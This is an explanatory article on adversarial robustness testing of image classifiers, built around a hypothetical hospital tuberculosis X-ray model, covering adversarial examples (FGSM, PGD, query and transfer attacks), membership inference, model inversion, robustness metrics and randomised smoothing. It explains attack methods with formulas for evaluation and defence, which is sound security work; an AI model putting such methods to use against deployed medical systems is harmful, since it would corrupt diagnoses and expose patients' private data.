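# Adversarial robustness testing of high-stakes AI models: adversarial examples, membership inference and model inversion

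## What is tested, and what an attacker can do

Adversarial robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model withstands attempts to make it fail or to extract information its owner did not mean to release. An ordinary test runs the model on new examples and counts the mistakes. In an adversarial test, the tester acts as the attacker, searches for the inputs or queries that do the most damage, and reports how often the search succeeds.

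Most of the work on classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several classes, concerns three attacks. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the classifier err without changing the correct answer. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Model inversion means using access to the trained model to reconstruct features of the training data or a likeness of one of the classes. Adversarial examples cause wrong decisions, while the other two attacks leave decisions unchanged but threaten the privacy of the people whose data was used to train the model.

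These attacks have separate histories. Adversarial examples against spam filters date to 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. Two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013. Membership inference began in work on published genomic statistics, outside machine learning.

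### How a classifier learns, and what it outputs

A classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from examples with known labels, such as X-rays that radiologists have already read. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the system predicts a label for each example and compares it with the known label to compute the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the backward pass, the system computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Lecture notes from MIT describe training as a search for the parameters θ that minimise loss(θ, x, y), where x is the input and y its label.

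An attacker can also use gradients to make a model's prediction worse. With the parameters θ fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x shows which direction to change each pixel slightly to increase the loss.

The network's last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines logits as the inputs to the softmax function, which turns them into positive confidence scores that sum to one. The score for class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, where z_k is the logit for class k. With two classes whose logits are 1.27 apart, the class with the higher logit gets a score of 78%. The model may be right less often than that, because modern neural networks tend to give scores that are too high.

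Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a positive finding. In Google's example, a patient's score stays at 0.95, but raising the threshold from 0.94 to 0.97 changes the diagnosis from positive to negative.

Google also gives counts for a model that looks for tumours:

| | Model predicts tumour | Model predicts no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 18 true positives | 1 false negative |
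| No tumour present | 6 false positives | 452 true negatives |

The true-positive rate is the share of real tumours that the model finds, here 18 of 19, or 94.7%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags, here 6 of 458, or 1.3%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 18 of 24, or 75%. Precision depends on how common tumours are, even when the other two rates don't change. With ten times as many healthy cases, the same model would raise 60 false alarms and still 18 correct ones, and precision would fall to 23%.

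The same arithmetic applies to membership inference, where a positive means the attacker concludes that a person's record was in the training data, and a false positive means that conclusion is wrong. A common summary figure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

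Membership inference is possible because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. When that gap is large, the model is overfitting, meaning it has learned quirks of particular examples that do not carry over to new data. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes the resulting signal as higher confidence or lower loss on training examples.

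A model can perform well on new patients and still leak whether a patient's data was used to train it. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on top of a fixed image model for chest X-rays. A linear classifier and a larger neural network did almost equally well on new patients, with diagnostic AUCs of 0.772 and 0.766. The membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.694 against the linear classifier and 0.907 against the network. A hospital that compared only diagnostic results would not see that the network leaks more.

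### A hospital model and three attacks on it

A use is high-stakes when a single error or leak can do a person serious harm that is hard to undo. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "high-stakes domains" without defining it in their glossary, but their examples fit this definition: cars that swerve into oncoming lanes, security systems that misidentify people wearing glasses, and leaked medical records. Medicine is the clearest example of a field where both wrong decisions and leaks can cause such harm. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) reports that most teams deploying models in medicine lack the statistical expertise, the software or the time for a formal security audit.

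A hypothetical hospital uses a classifier to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, a disease many patients would not want an employer or neighbour to know about. The hospital trained the model on scans from its own tuberculosis clinic, some from patients with the disease and others from people the clinic examined and cleared. Staff upload a scan and get back a confidence score.

Someone who needs a clean result, perhaps for a visa, could alter the image file before it reaches the model. Eniolade mentions two further motives for altering medical inputs, insurance fraud and avoiding an automated screening flag. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about one step on a 256-level grey scale. On a two-class task,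 these accuracies would be worse than chance, because the attack steers the model towards the wrong answer.

An attacker who has a colleague's chest X-ray can use membership inference to try to find out whether the colleague was a patient at the clinic. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that membership inference confirms the presence of a person about whom the attacker already knows something, so the attacker needs something like the X-ray to start from. The attacker submits the scan to the hospital's model and notes the score. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best current attacks compare this score with scores from reference models to judge whether a score this high is more likely to come from a model trained on the scan or from one that was not. The attack needs only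 one query to the hospital's model.

What a correct answer discloses depends on who was in the training set. In the tuberculosis example, it reveals that the person visited the clinic, which is damaging enough, but not whether they had the disease, because the clinic also supplied scans of people it had cleared. A correct answer reveals more in Knolle and colleagues' example, a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work, because every patient in the training data had cancer. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) makes the same point about a model trained only on the records of HIV patients.

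Model inversion aims to recover what the training data looked like, but against this hospital it would probably yield less than the name suggests. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) shows synthetic chest X-rays that the attack generated for the classes of a diagnostic model, using a separate public X-ray collection. Vassilev and colleagues describe the output of model inversion as images similar in meaning to the training images, and say that the method cannot directly reconstruct the training data. For the hospital, that would mean a picture of a typical tuberculous lung, which is already available in textbooks. The privacy risk is greater for a face-recognition system, because each class is one person and an image representing the class would resemble that person.

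Definitions of model inversion vary. Zhou (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, includes reconstructing actual training examples, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts recovering either an individual's data or a representative record for a class. Recovering real records is possible in some settings. Vassilev and colleagues cite one method that works from a neural network's parameters and another that assumes the attacker already has every other training record. Readers should check which of these results a claim of successful inversion refers to.

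### The NIST taxonomy

A test result holds only for a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides terms for describing threat models. It separates predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI, and sorts attacks on predictive systems by stage, goal, capability and knowledge.

An attack takes place during either training or deployment. The taxonomy lists three attacker goals. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

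Capabilities are what the attacker can access or control: part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment (which NIST calls "testing data control"), or only the model's predictions in response to queries. The sixth capability NIST lists, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

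The three attacks on the hospital model then look like this:

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability | Typical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Deployment | Integrity violation | Control of the scan that the model receives, often with query access | Anything from full knowledge to none |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy compromise | Query access | Usually outputs only, plus the patient's record |
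| Model inversion | Deployment | Privacy compromise | Query access, sometimes the parameters | Varies by method |

Test results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients directly. Few outsiders have this knowledge, but testing for it shows what a worst-case attacker could do. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also covers an attacker who knows which defences are in place.

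In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final label. Having only the label makes the attack harder. Some attackers don't use the target's outputs at all. They build an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

Grey-box access is partial access, between white-box and black-box. The attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or might have data similar to the training data.

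"Black-box" can make an attack sound more ignorant than it is. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using only their confidence scores, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They trained nothing for this attack and borrowed a single ready-made model from a third dataset as their reference. But they did hold the scans whose membership they were testing. (Members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the figures are not comparable with those from the usual set-up, which draws both from one dataset.)

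Four related attacks need separate tests. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training so that the finished classifier misbehaves. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a scenario in which an insider with access to a hospital's image archive causes a pneumonia model to miss cases in one demographic group. In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn the model's parameters or build a working copy. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and tries to infer a sensitive field. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn about the training set as a whole, such as what fraction of the clinic's patients belonged to a particular ethnic group, without necessarily identifying anyone.

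### Why testing with random noise is not enough

Scans are often blurred or grainy without any attack. A hospital should test for this too, but it is a different test, because a model can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still be easy to attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested classifiers for chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal images. Random noise of a few percent did not substantially change the prediction on a clean image, whereas the deliberate perturbations they discuss, which are designed to change it, are typically within 1%. They use this contrast to detect attacks by adding noise to an image and checking whether the prediction jumps. The check detected four standard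 attacks at high rates, but those rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about it and designs around it.

A simplified model shows why the direction of a change matters. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with every weight equal to w or −w, and each pixel may move up or down by ε. If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about εw√n. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction, for a total of εwn. That is √n times as far, or 224 times for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Even if the random noise is three times larger per pixel, the deliberate change moves the score about 75 times as far. Real networks are not linear, so the exact factor is only illustrative, but a test that averages over random noise will almost never find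 the direction an attacker would choose.

Real attackers don't always use the optimal perturbation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring. Any of these could happen to an image by accident, and a test limited to gradient-based perturbations would miss them.

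## Adversarial examples and how they are found

To find an adversarial example, an attacker starts from an input x with correct label y and searches for a perturbation δ, a set of changes to the pixels, that makes the classifier wrong about x + δ. In a fixed-budget search, the attacker may change the input only so much and tries to do the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

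maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where L is the loss, the parameters θ stay fixed, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. S usually contains every perturbation up to a size ε, the perturbation budget. In a minimum-distance search, the attacker has to change the label and looks for the smallest δ that does it.

Either search can be untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong label, or targeted, where the attacker needs one particular label. For a model with only two classes, the two are equivalent.

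### Measuring the size of a change

The L∞ distance (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the square root. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. These measures can disagree about which of two changes is bigger. For an image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1:

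| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 3.14 | 314 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for small colour photographs, allows a faint change to the whole image but rules out a single white dot. An L2 budget of 1 allows the dot but rules out changing the whole image by that much.

Suppose the hospital's tuberculosis classifier is linear, like the model described earlier, with 10,000 pixels and a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each. Its score is the logit for tuberculosis minus the logit for no tuberculosis. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 moves every pixel by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 8/255 × 100 ≈ 3.14. If the attacker instead chose each pixel's direction at random, the score would typically change by ε times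 the L2 norm of the weights, or 8/255 × 1 ≈ 0.03.

A scan that the model flags with 95% confidence has a score of 2.94. The random noise changes that confidence by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The attack lowers it to 45%, so the patient gets a clean result. The smallest L∞ change that brings the confidence down to 50% is 2.94/100, or 7.5/255, so the attacker's budget is only just large enough.

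### Attacks that use the gradient

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to a given image the gradient of the loss with respect to the input does much the same job. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker needs only one forward and one backward pass. They then add ε to every pixel with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative gradient, regardless of the gradient's size.

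For a linear two-class model, this is the worst possible change. With ε at 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For a neural network, it only approximates the worst change, but it made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

One big step assumes that the gradient at the original image is still a good guide at the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

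x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces the image with the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the budget. With an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Four upward steps take the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

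PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack, even though a stronger attack exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers therefore start it from several random points and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images to see how much the starting point mattered. The final perturbations were almost perpendicular to one another, but their losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The result is decent evidence for the small image sets they used (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes), but it doesn't rule out isolated inputs that a gradient-based search would never reach. Many evaluations now run AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, instead of PGD alone.

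The method also works on much larger models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used untargeted PGD to lower the accuracy of two open models that answer questions about images. The model that was more accurate on clean images lost more accuracy under attack.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, whereas a minimum-distance attack gives the size of the smallest successful change it found, so a tester can see which images lie closest to an error.

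The early attack by Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", was of this type. According to the NIST taxonomy, it uses a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, to minimise the L2 size of the perturbation while requiring the model to predict the target class. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, which makes the nearest decision boundary easy to compute. For the linear tuberculosis model, for example, the L2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by the L2 size of the weights, 2.94/1. The Carlini-Wagner attack combines a small distance and a high logit for the target class as goals in one formula. It has versions for L2, L∞ and L0, which counts how many pixels change.

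The distance found is only ever an upper limit. A better search might find a smaller change.

### Attacks without access to the model

An outsider attacking the hospital's model can't compute its gradients, but can estimate them if the system returns confidence scores. The attacker changes the image slightly, submits it, and sees how much the score moves. Testing 10,000 pixels one at a time would take at least 10,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks change many pixels at once in random patterns and combine the results.

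The Boundary Attack can be used when a system returns only a label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, correctly classified image in small random steps, rejecting any step after which the model gets it right. Later attacks make better use of each query, and according to NIST recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily make that many queries to an online service with no limit on use, but a visa applicant who gets only one chest X-ray can't.

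A transfer attack is built on a substitute model without querying the target. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often this works between networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting parameters. Targeted PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded on 99.6% of attempts against the network it was designed for. On a freshly trained network, the same images produced the target class 52.1% of the time. A real attacker's substitute would usually be less similar to the target.

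Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite earlier work that says transfer depends on the size of the target's input gradients, how closely the substitute's gradients align with them, and how much the loss used to build the attack varies. They argue that testing every possible substitute is impossible, and propose using at least one that processes images much as the target does and at least one that doesn't. The proposal is sensible, but they don't report an experiment showing that it catches more attacks.

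### Text, records and physical objects

Images are easy to attack partly because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words can't, so an attacker has to choose among whole edits that preserve the text's meaning, such as swapping one word for another. In practice, the attacker lists the allowed edits, tries them, and keeps those that raise the loss most.

Tabular data has similar problems. In a patient's record, age and blood pressure have different units, so a single ε for all columns makes little sense, and some combinations of values are impossible. NIST describes two studies of network-security classifiers in which attacks designed for images produced data that could not occur. One solution was to learn the rules that valid records follow and project each altered record back to one that satisfies them, much as PGD projects an image back into its perturbation budget. For malware, the attacker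 must also build a program that has the altered features and still runs.

Physical attacks have to survive the camera. A printed pattern that works from one angle may fail from another, so attackers optimise over many viewing conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

maximise the average of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) over transformations t

Each t is a simulated change of angle, distance or lighting. At every step the attacker draws a few of these, averages the gradients and updates the pattern. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a standalone sign classifier. Attacks like these often limit the change to a particular area, such as the eyeglass frames, but allow it to be plainly visible.

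### Hard cases for the definition

A change can stay within the formula's size limit and still alter the correct answer, which the definition in words does not allow. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier could label those images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their budget of 0.25 for handwritten digits by arguing that the images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. The same budget could erase a lesion from a chest X-ray.

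In medicine, "correct answer" can also mean either the patient's true condition or what the image shows. If an attacker paints over a tuberculosis lesion so well that a radiologist would read the scan as normal, the patient still has tuberculosis, but the image no longer shows it. This is better described as a forged scan than as an adversarial example. A classifier that labels it normal has read the image correctly, so making the classifier more robust wouldn't help.

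For many inputs, such as a row of network traffic or a loan application, people can't tell by looking whether a small edit has changed the right answer. The tester then needs either a fact from outside the model, such as whether an altered piece of malware still does harm when it runs, or an explicit rule about which edits should make no difference. A £200 change in an applicant's stated income probably shouldn't change a loan decision, but somebody has to decide that before the test.

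A classifier can also give confident answers to inputs that belong to no class. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above 50%. It made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Some researchers call such inputs Type I adversarial examples, after the Type I error (false positive) in statistics, because the model reports something that isn't there. The term also covers inputs altered so heavily that the correct answer changes but the model's prediction doesn't. Small changes that flip the prediction produce Type II examples. Tests limited to small changes to real images don't include pure noise, so a hospital worried that a blank or corrupted upload will come back as "no tuberculosis" has to test for that separately.

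An ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies satisfies the formula with δ equal to zero, but it isn't an adversarial example because nobody altered it. Robust accuracy still counts it as a failure, while Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define attack success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

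### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about this. The main explanations overlap, and most of them have good evidence for part of the phenomenon.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes add up. Researchers had earlier suspected overfitting and the networks' extreme non-linearity. Linearity explained why such a crude one-step attack works. It also offered an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different models learn roughly the same weights for the same task, a change in the same direction will hurt all of them. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

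Evidence contradicts the strict version of this theory. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so if the theory were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, which a linear model would not allow. Small effects can still add up in a network that isn't linear, so the arithmetic of the linear example still helps explain why the number of pixels matters.

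A second group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point can lie close to the edge of a region, so a classifier that is wrong in a small region may have errors near almost every input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable even for a perfect classifier, provided that the inputs are spread throughout the space of possible images and no class is too concentrated. Real photographs aren't spread out like that. The same paper reviews another result, that adversarial examples are avoidable only if each class occupies a volume that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, which may well be true of natural images. People also classify images with these perturbations without trouble, which suggests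 that a robust classifier of photographs can exist.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the model rather than the data. They estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A standard CIFAR-10 network needed about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class needed roughly 20. If the "cat" region extends across nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to it. This would also explain the nonsense inputs. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

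The method finds these images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network classifies it with high confidence, so some of the high dimension comes from the noise. But it still matters that a network classifies so many different adjusted noise images as cats. The comparison across networks is a correlation, so it doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

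The best-known explanation is that adversarial examples arise from features of the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input, and non-robust otherwise. Suppose a faint texture is 0.01 brighter than average in every tuberculosis scan and 0.01 darker in every other scan. It predicts the label perfectly, so the model will learn to use it, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) can reverse it.

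To show that real data contains such features, the team perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a standard network would assign each one to a wrong class, then relabelled the images with those classes. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. The team trained a new network on this set and tested it on unperturbed, correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong classes were chosen at random and 43.7% when each class was always mapped to the same wrong one, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could only have learned to classify the photographs from the perturbations. The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will pick up the same fragile patterns.

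One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) found that such traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. They explain the 43.7% result poorly, because the robust features in that version consistently point to the wrong answer and should have pushed accuracy below chance.

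Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He built perturbations that fool one network while ten others still classify the image correctly. These succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%. He also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, but the trained network had fitted the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 could flip its classification of almost any image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, and that their account of transfer allows for examples that neither transfer nor help a network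 learn. Both sides seem to be right. This matters to testers because a model can resist every transferred attack and still have adversarial examples of its own.

It is also unclear how meaningful the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they help networks trained on labels but are much less useful to networks that learn from images without labels, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts than to real features. But they may be less alien to people than the original paper suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

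A newer explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its internal activity. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are active at once. But if a target feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, an attacker who activates each of the 50 by 0.1 shifts the target by 0.5.

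Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against itself, reduced superposition. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and it dropped when they formed opposite pairs. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect evidence in one direction: the internal activity of more robust versions was easier to break down into separate features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. It attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to correlations in the data, which lead different networks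 to arrange their features in similar ways.

The data explanation and the superposition explanation may describe the same thing at different levels. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 non-robust ones. This result does not firmly link the two explanations, because Elimadi had made the non-robust features 30 times weaker than the robust ones. An attack could easily overwhelm such weak features, so training would be expected to drop them. Nobody yet knows whether the same happens in a network trained on real images.

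## What a robustness score measures

Robustness reports commonly use four numbers, which can give very different impressions of the same model. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation the attack finds within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes the intended error, and testers usually attack only inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand. The smallest successful perturbation is the size of the smallest change to a particular input that makes the model misclassify it. The certified radius is a distance around an input within which the prediction provably can't change.

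Suppose the hospital tests its tuberculosis classifier on ten scans with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The figures below are invented, and all distances are in steps of 1/255:

| Scan | Correct before attack | Certified radius | Smallest change the attack found | Smallest change that exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | – | – |
| 2 | No | – | – | – |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 5 | 3 |
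| 5 | Yes | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | Yes | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 7 | Yes | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 8 | Yes | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 9 | Yes | 9 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | Yes | 10 | 24 | 18 |

In a real test, nobody would know the values in the last column. Without an attack, the model gets 8 of the 10 scans right, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The attack succeeds within the budget on scans 3, 4 and 5, so its success rate is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, and robust accuracy is 5 out of 10, or 50%. But the attack missed a change of 7/255 that would have worked on scan 6, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. Only scans 9 and 10 have a certified radius of at least 8/255, so certified accuracy is 20%.

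Robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, here 80% × 62.5% = 50%. A model with a clean accuracy of 40% and the same attack success rate would have a robust accuracy of 25%, so a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee a high robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. The same attack would leave it at 70% with a budget of 4/255 and at 20% with a budget of 16/255.

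### Upper and lower bounds

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means no known method stays fast as networks grow. Testers therefore have to use bounds on robust accuracy instead of the exact value.

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. Each success is a specific altered image that anyone can check, but a failure may only mean that the search was poor, so a better attack can only lower the bound. A certificate gives a lower bound because it proves that no allowed change to that input causes an error, but a missing certificate may only mean that the proof method was too weak. In the example, the lower bound is 20% and the upper bound is 50%.

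Provable accuracy and accuracy under attack can be much closer. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of the paper, lists one small network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and 32.64% under attack. Only about 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are therefore neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. However, the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and its designers trained it specifically to be certifiable. Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often greatly understate the robustness of networks without such training.

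Both bounds apply only to the inputs in the test. If the hospital tests 200 scans and finds a robust accuracy of 50%, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes it possible to certify large networks by changing how they make predictions. It starts with any base classifier f. To classify a scan x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below

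R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.58. For p = 0.9 the radius falls to 0.32, and for p = 0.5 it is zero.

In the two-class proof, suppose the answer for x is "tuberculosis" and an attacker adds a change δ. The noisy copies are now centred on x + δ, and the answer survives if f still returns "tuberculosis" for more than half of them. The proof assumes only that f returned "tuberculosis" for a share p of the copies around x. Among all classifiers that meet this condition, the one that does worst after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and returns "tuberculosis" for everything on the near side. For the near side to hold a share p of the original copies, the boundary must lie σ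 · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. If the attacker moves the centre less than that distance towards the boundary, more than half of the copies stay on the near side, so the answer survives for this classifier and for every other f with the same p.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the probability q of the runner-up class, and the formula is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, testers usually replace q with 1 − p, the largest value it could have. This gives the simpler formula again, which never overstates the radius but can understate it. If the top class has a probability of 45% and the runner-up 20%, the full formula with σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of 0.09, while the simpler one certifies none.

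Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies limits the radius they can certify. With σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is about 0.95 if all 100,000 copies agree, and about 0.62 if all of 1,000 copies agree. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds.

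With a noise level of σ = 0.25, a smoothed ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

The guarantee has several gaps that matter to a hospital:

- It covers the smoothed classifier. If the hospital deploys the base network without the noise and the voting, it has no guarantee at all.
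- It covers L2 changes, and a radius of 0.58 is small by that measure. On a scan of 10,000 pixels, an attacker who stays within it can change every pixel by only about 1.5/255, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 change of 3.14.
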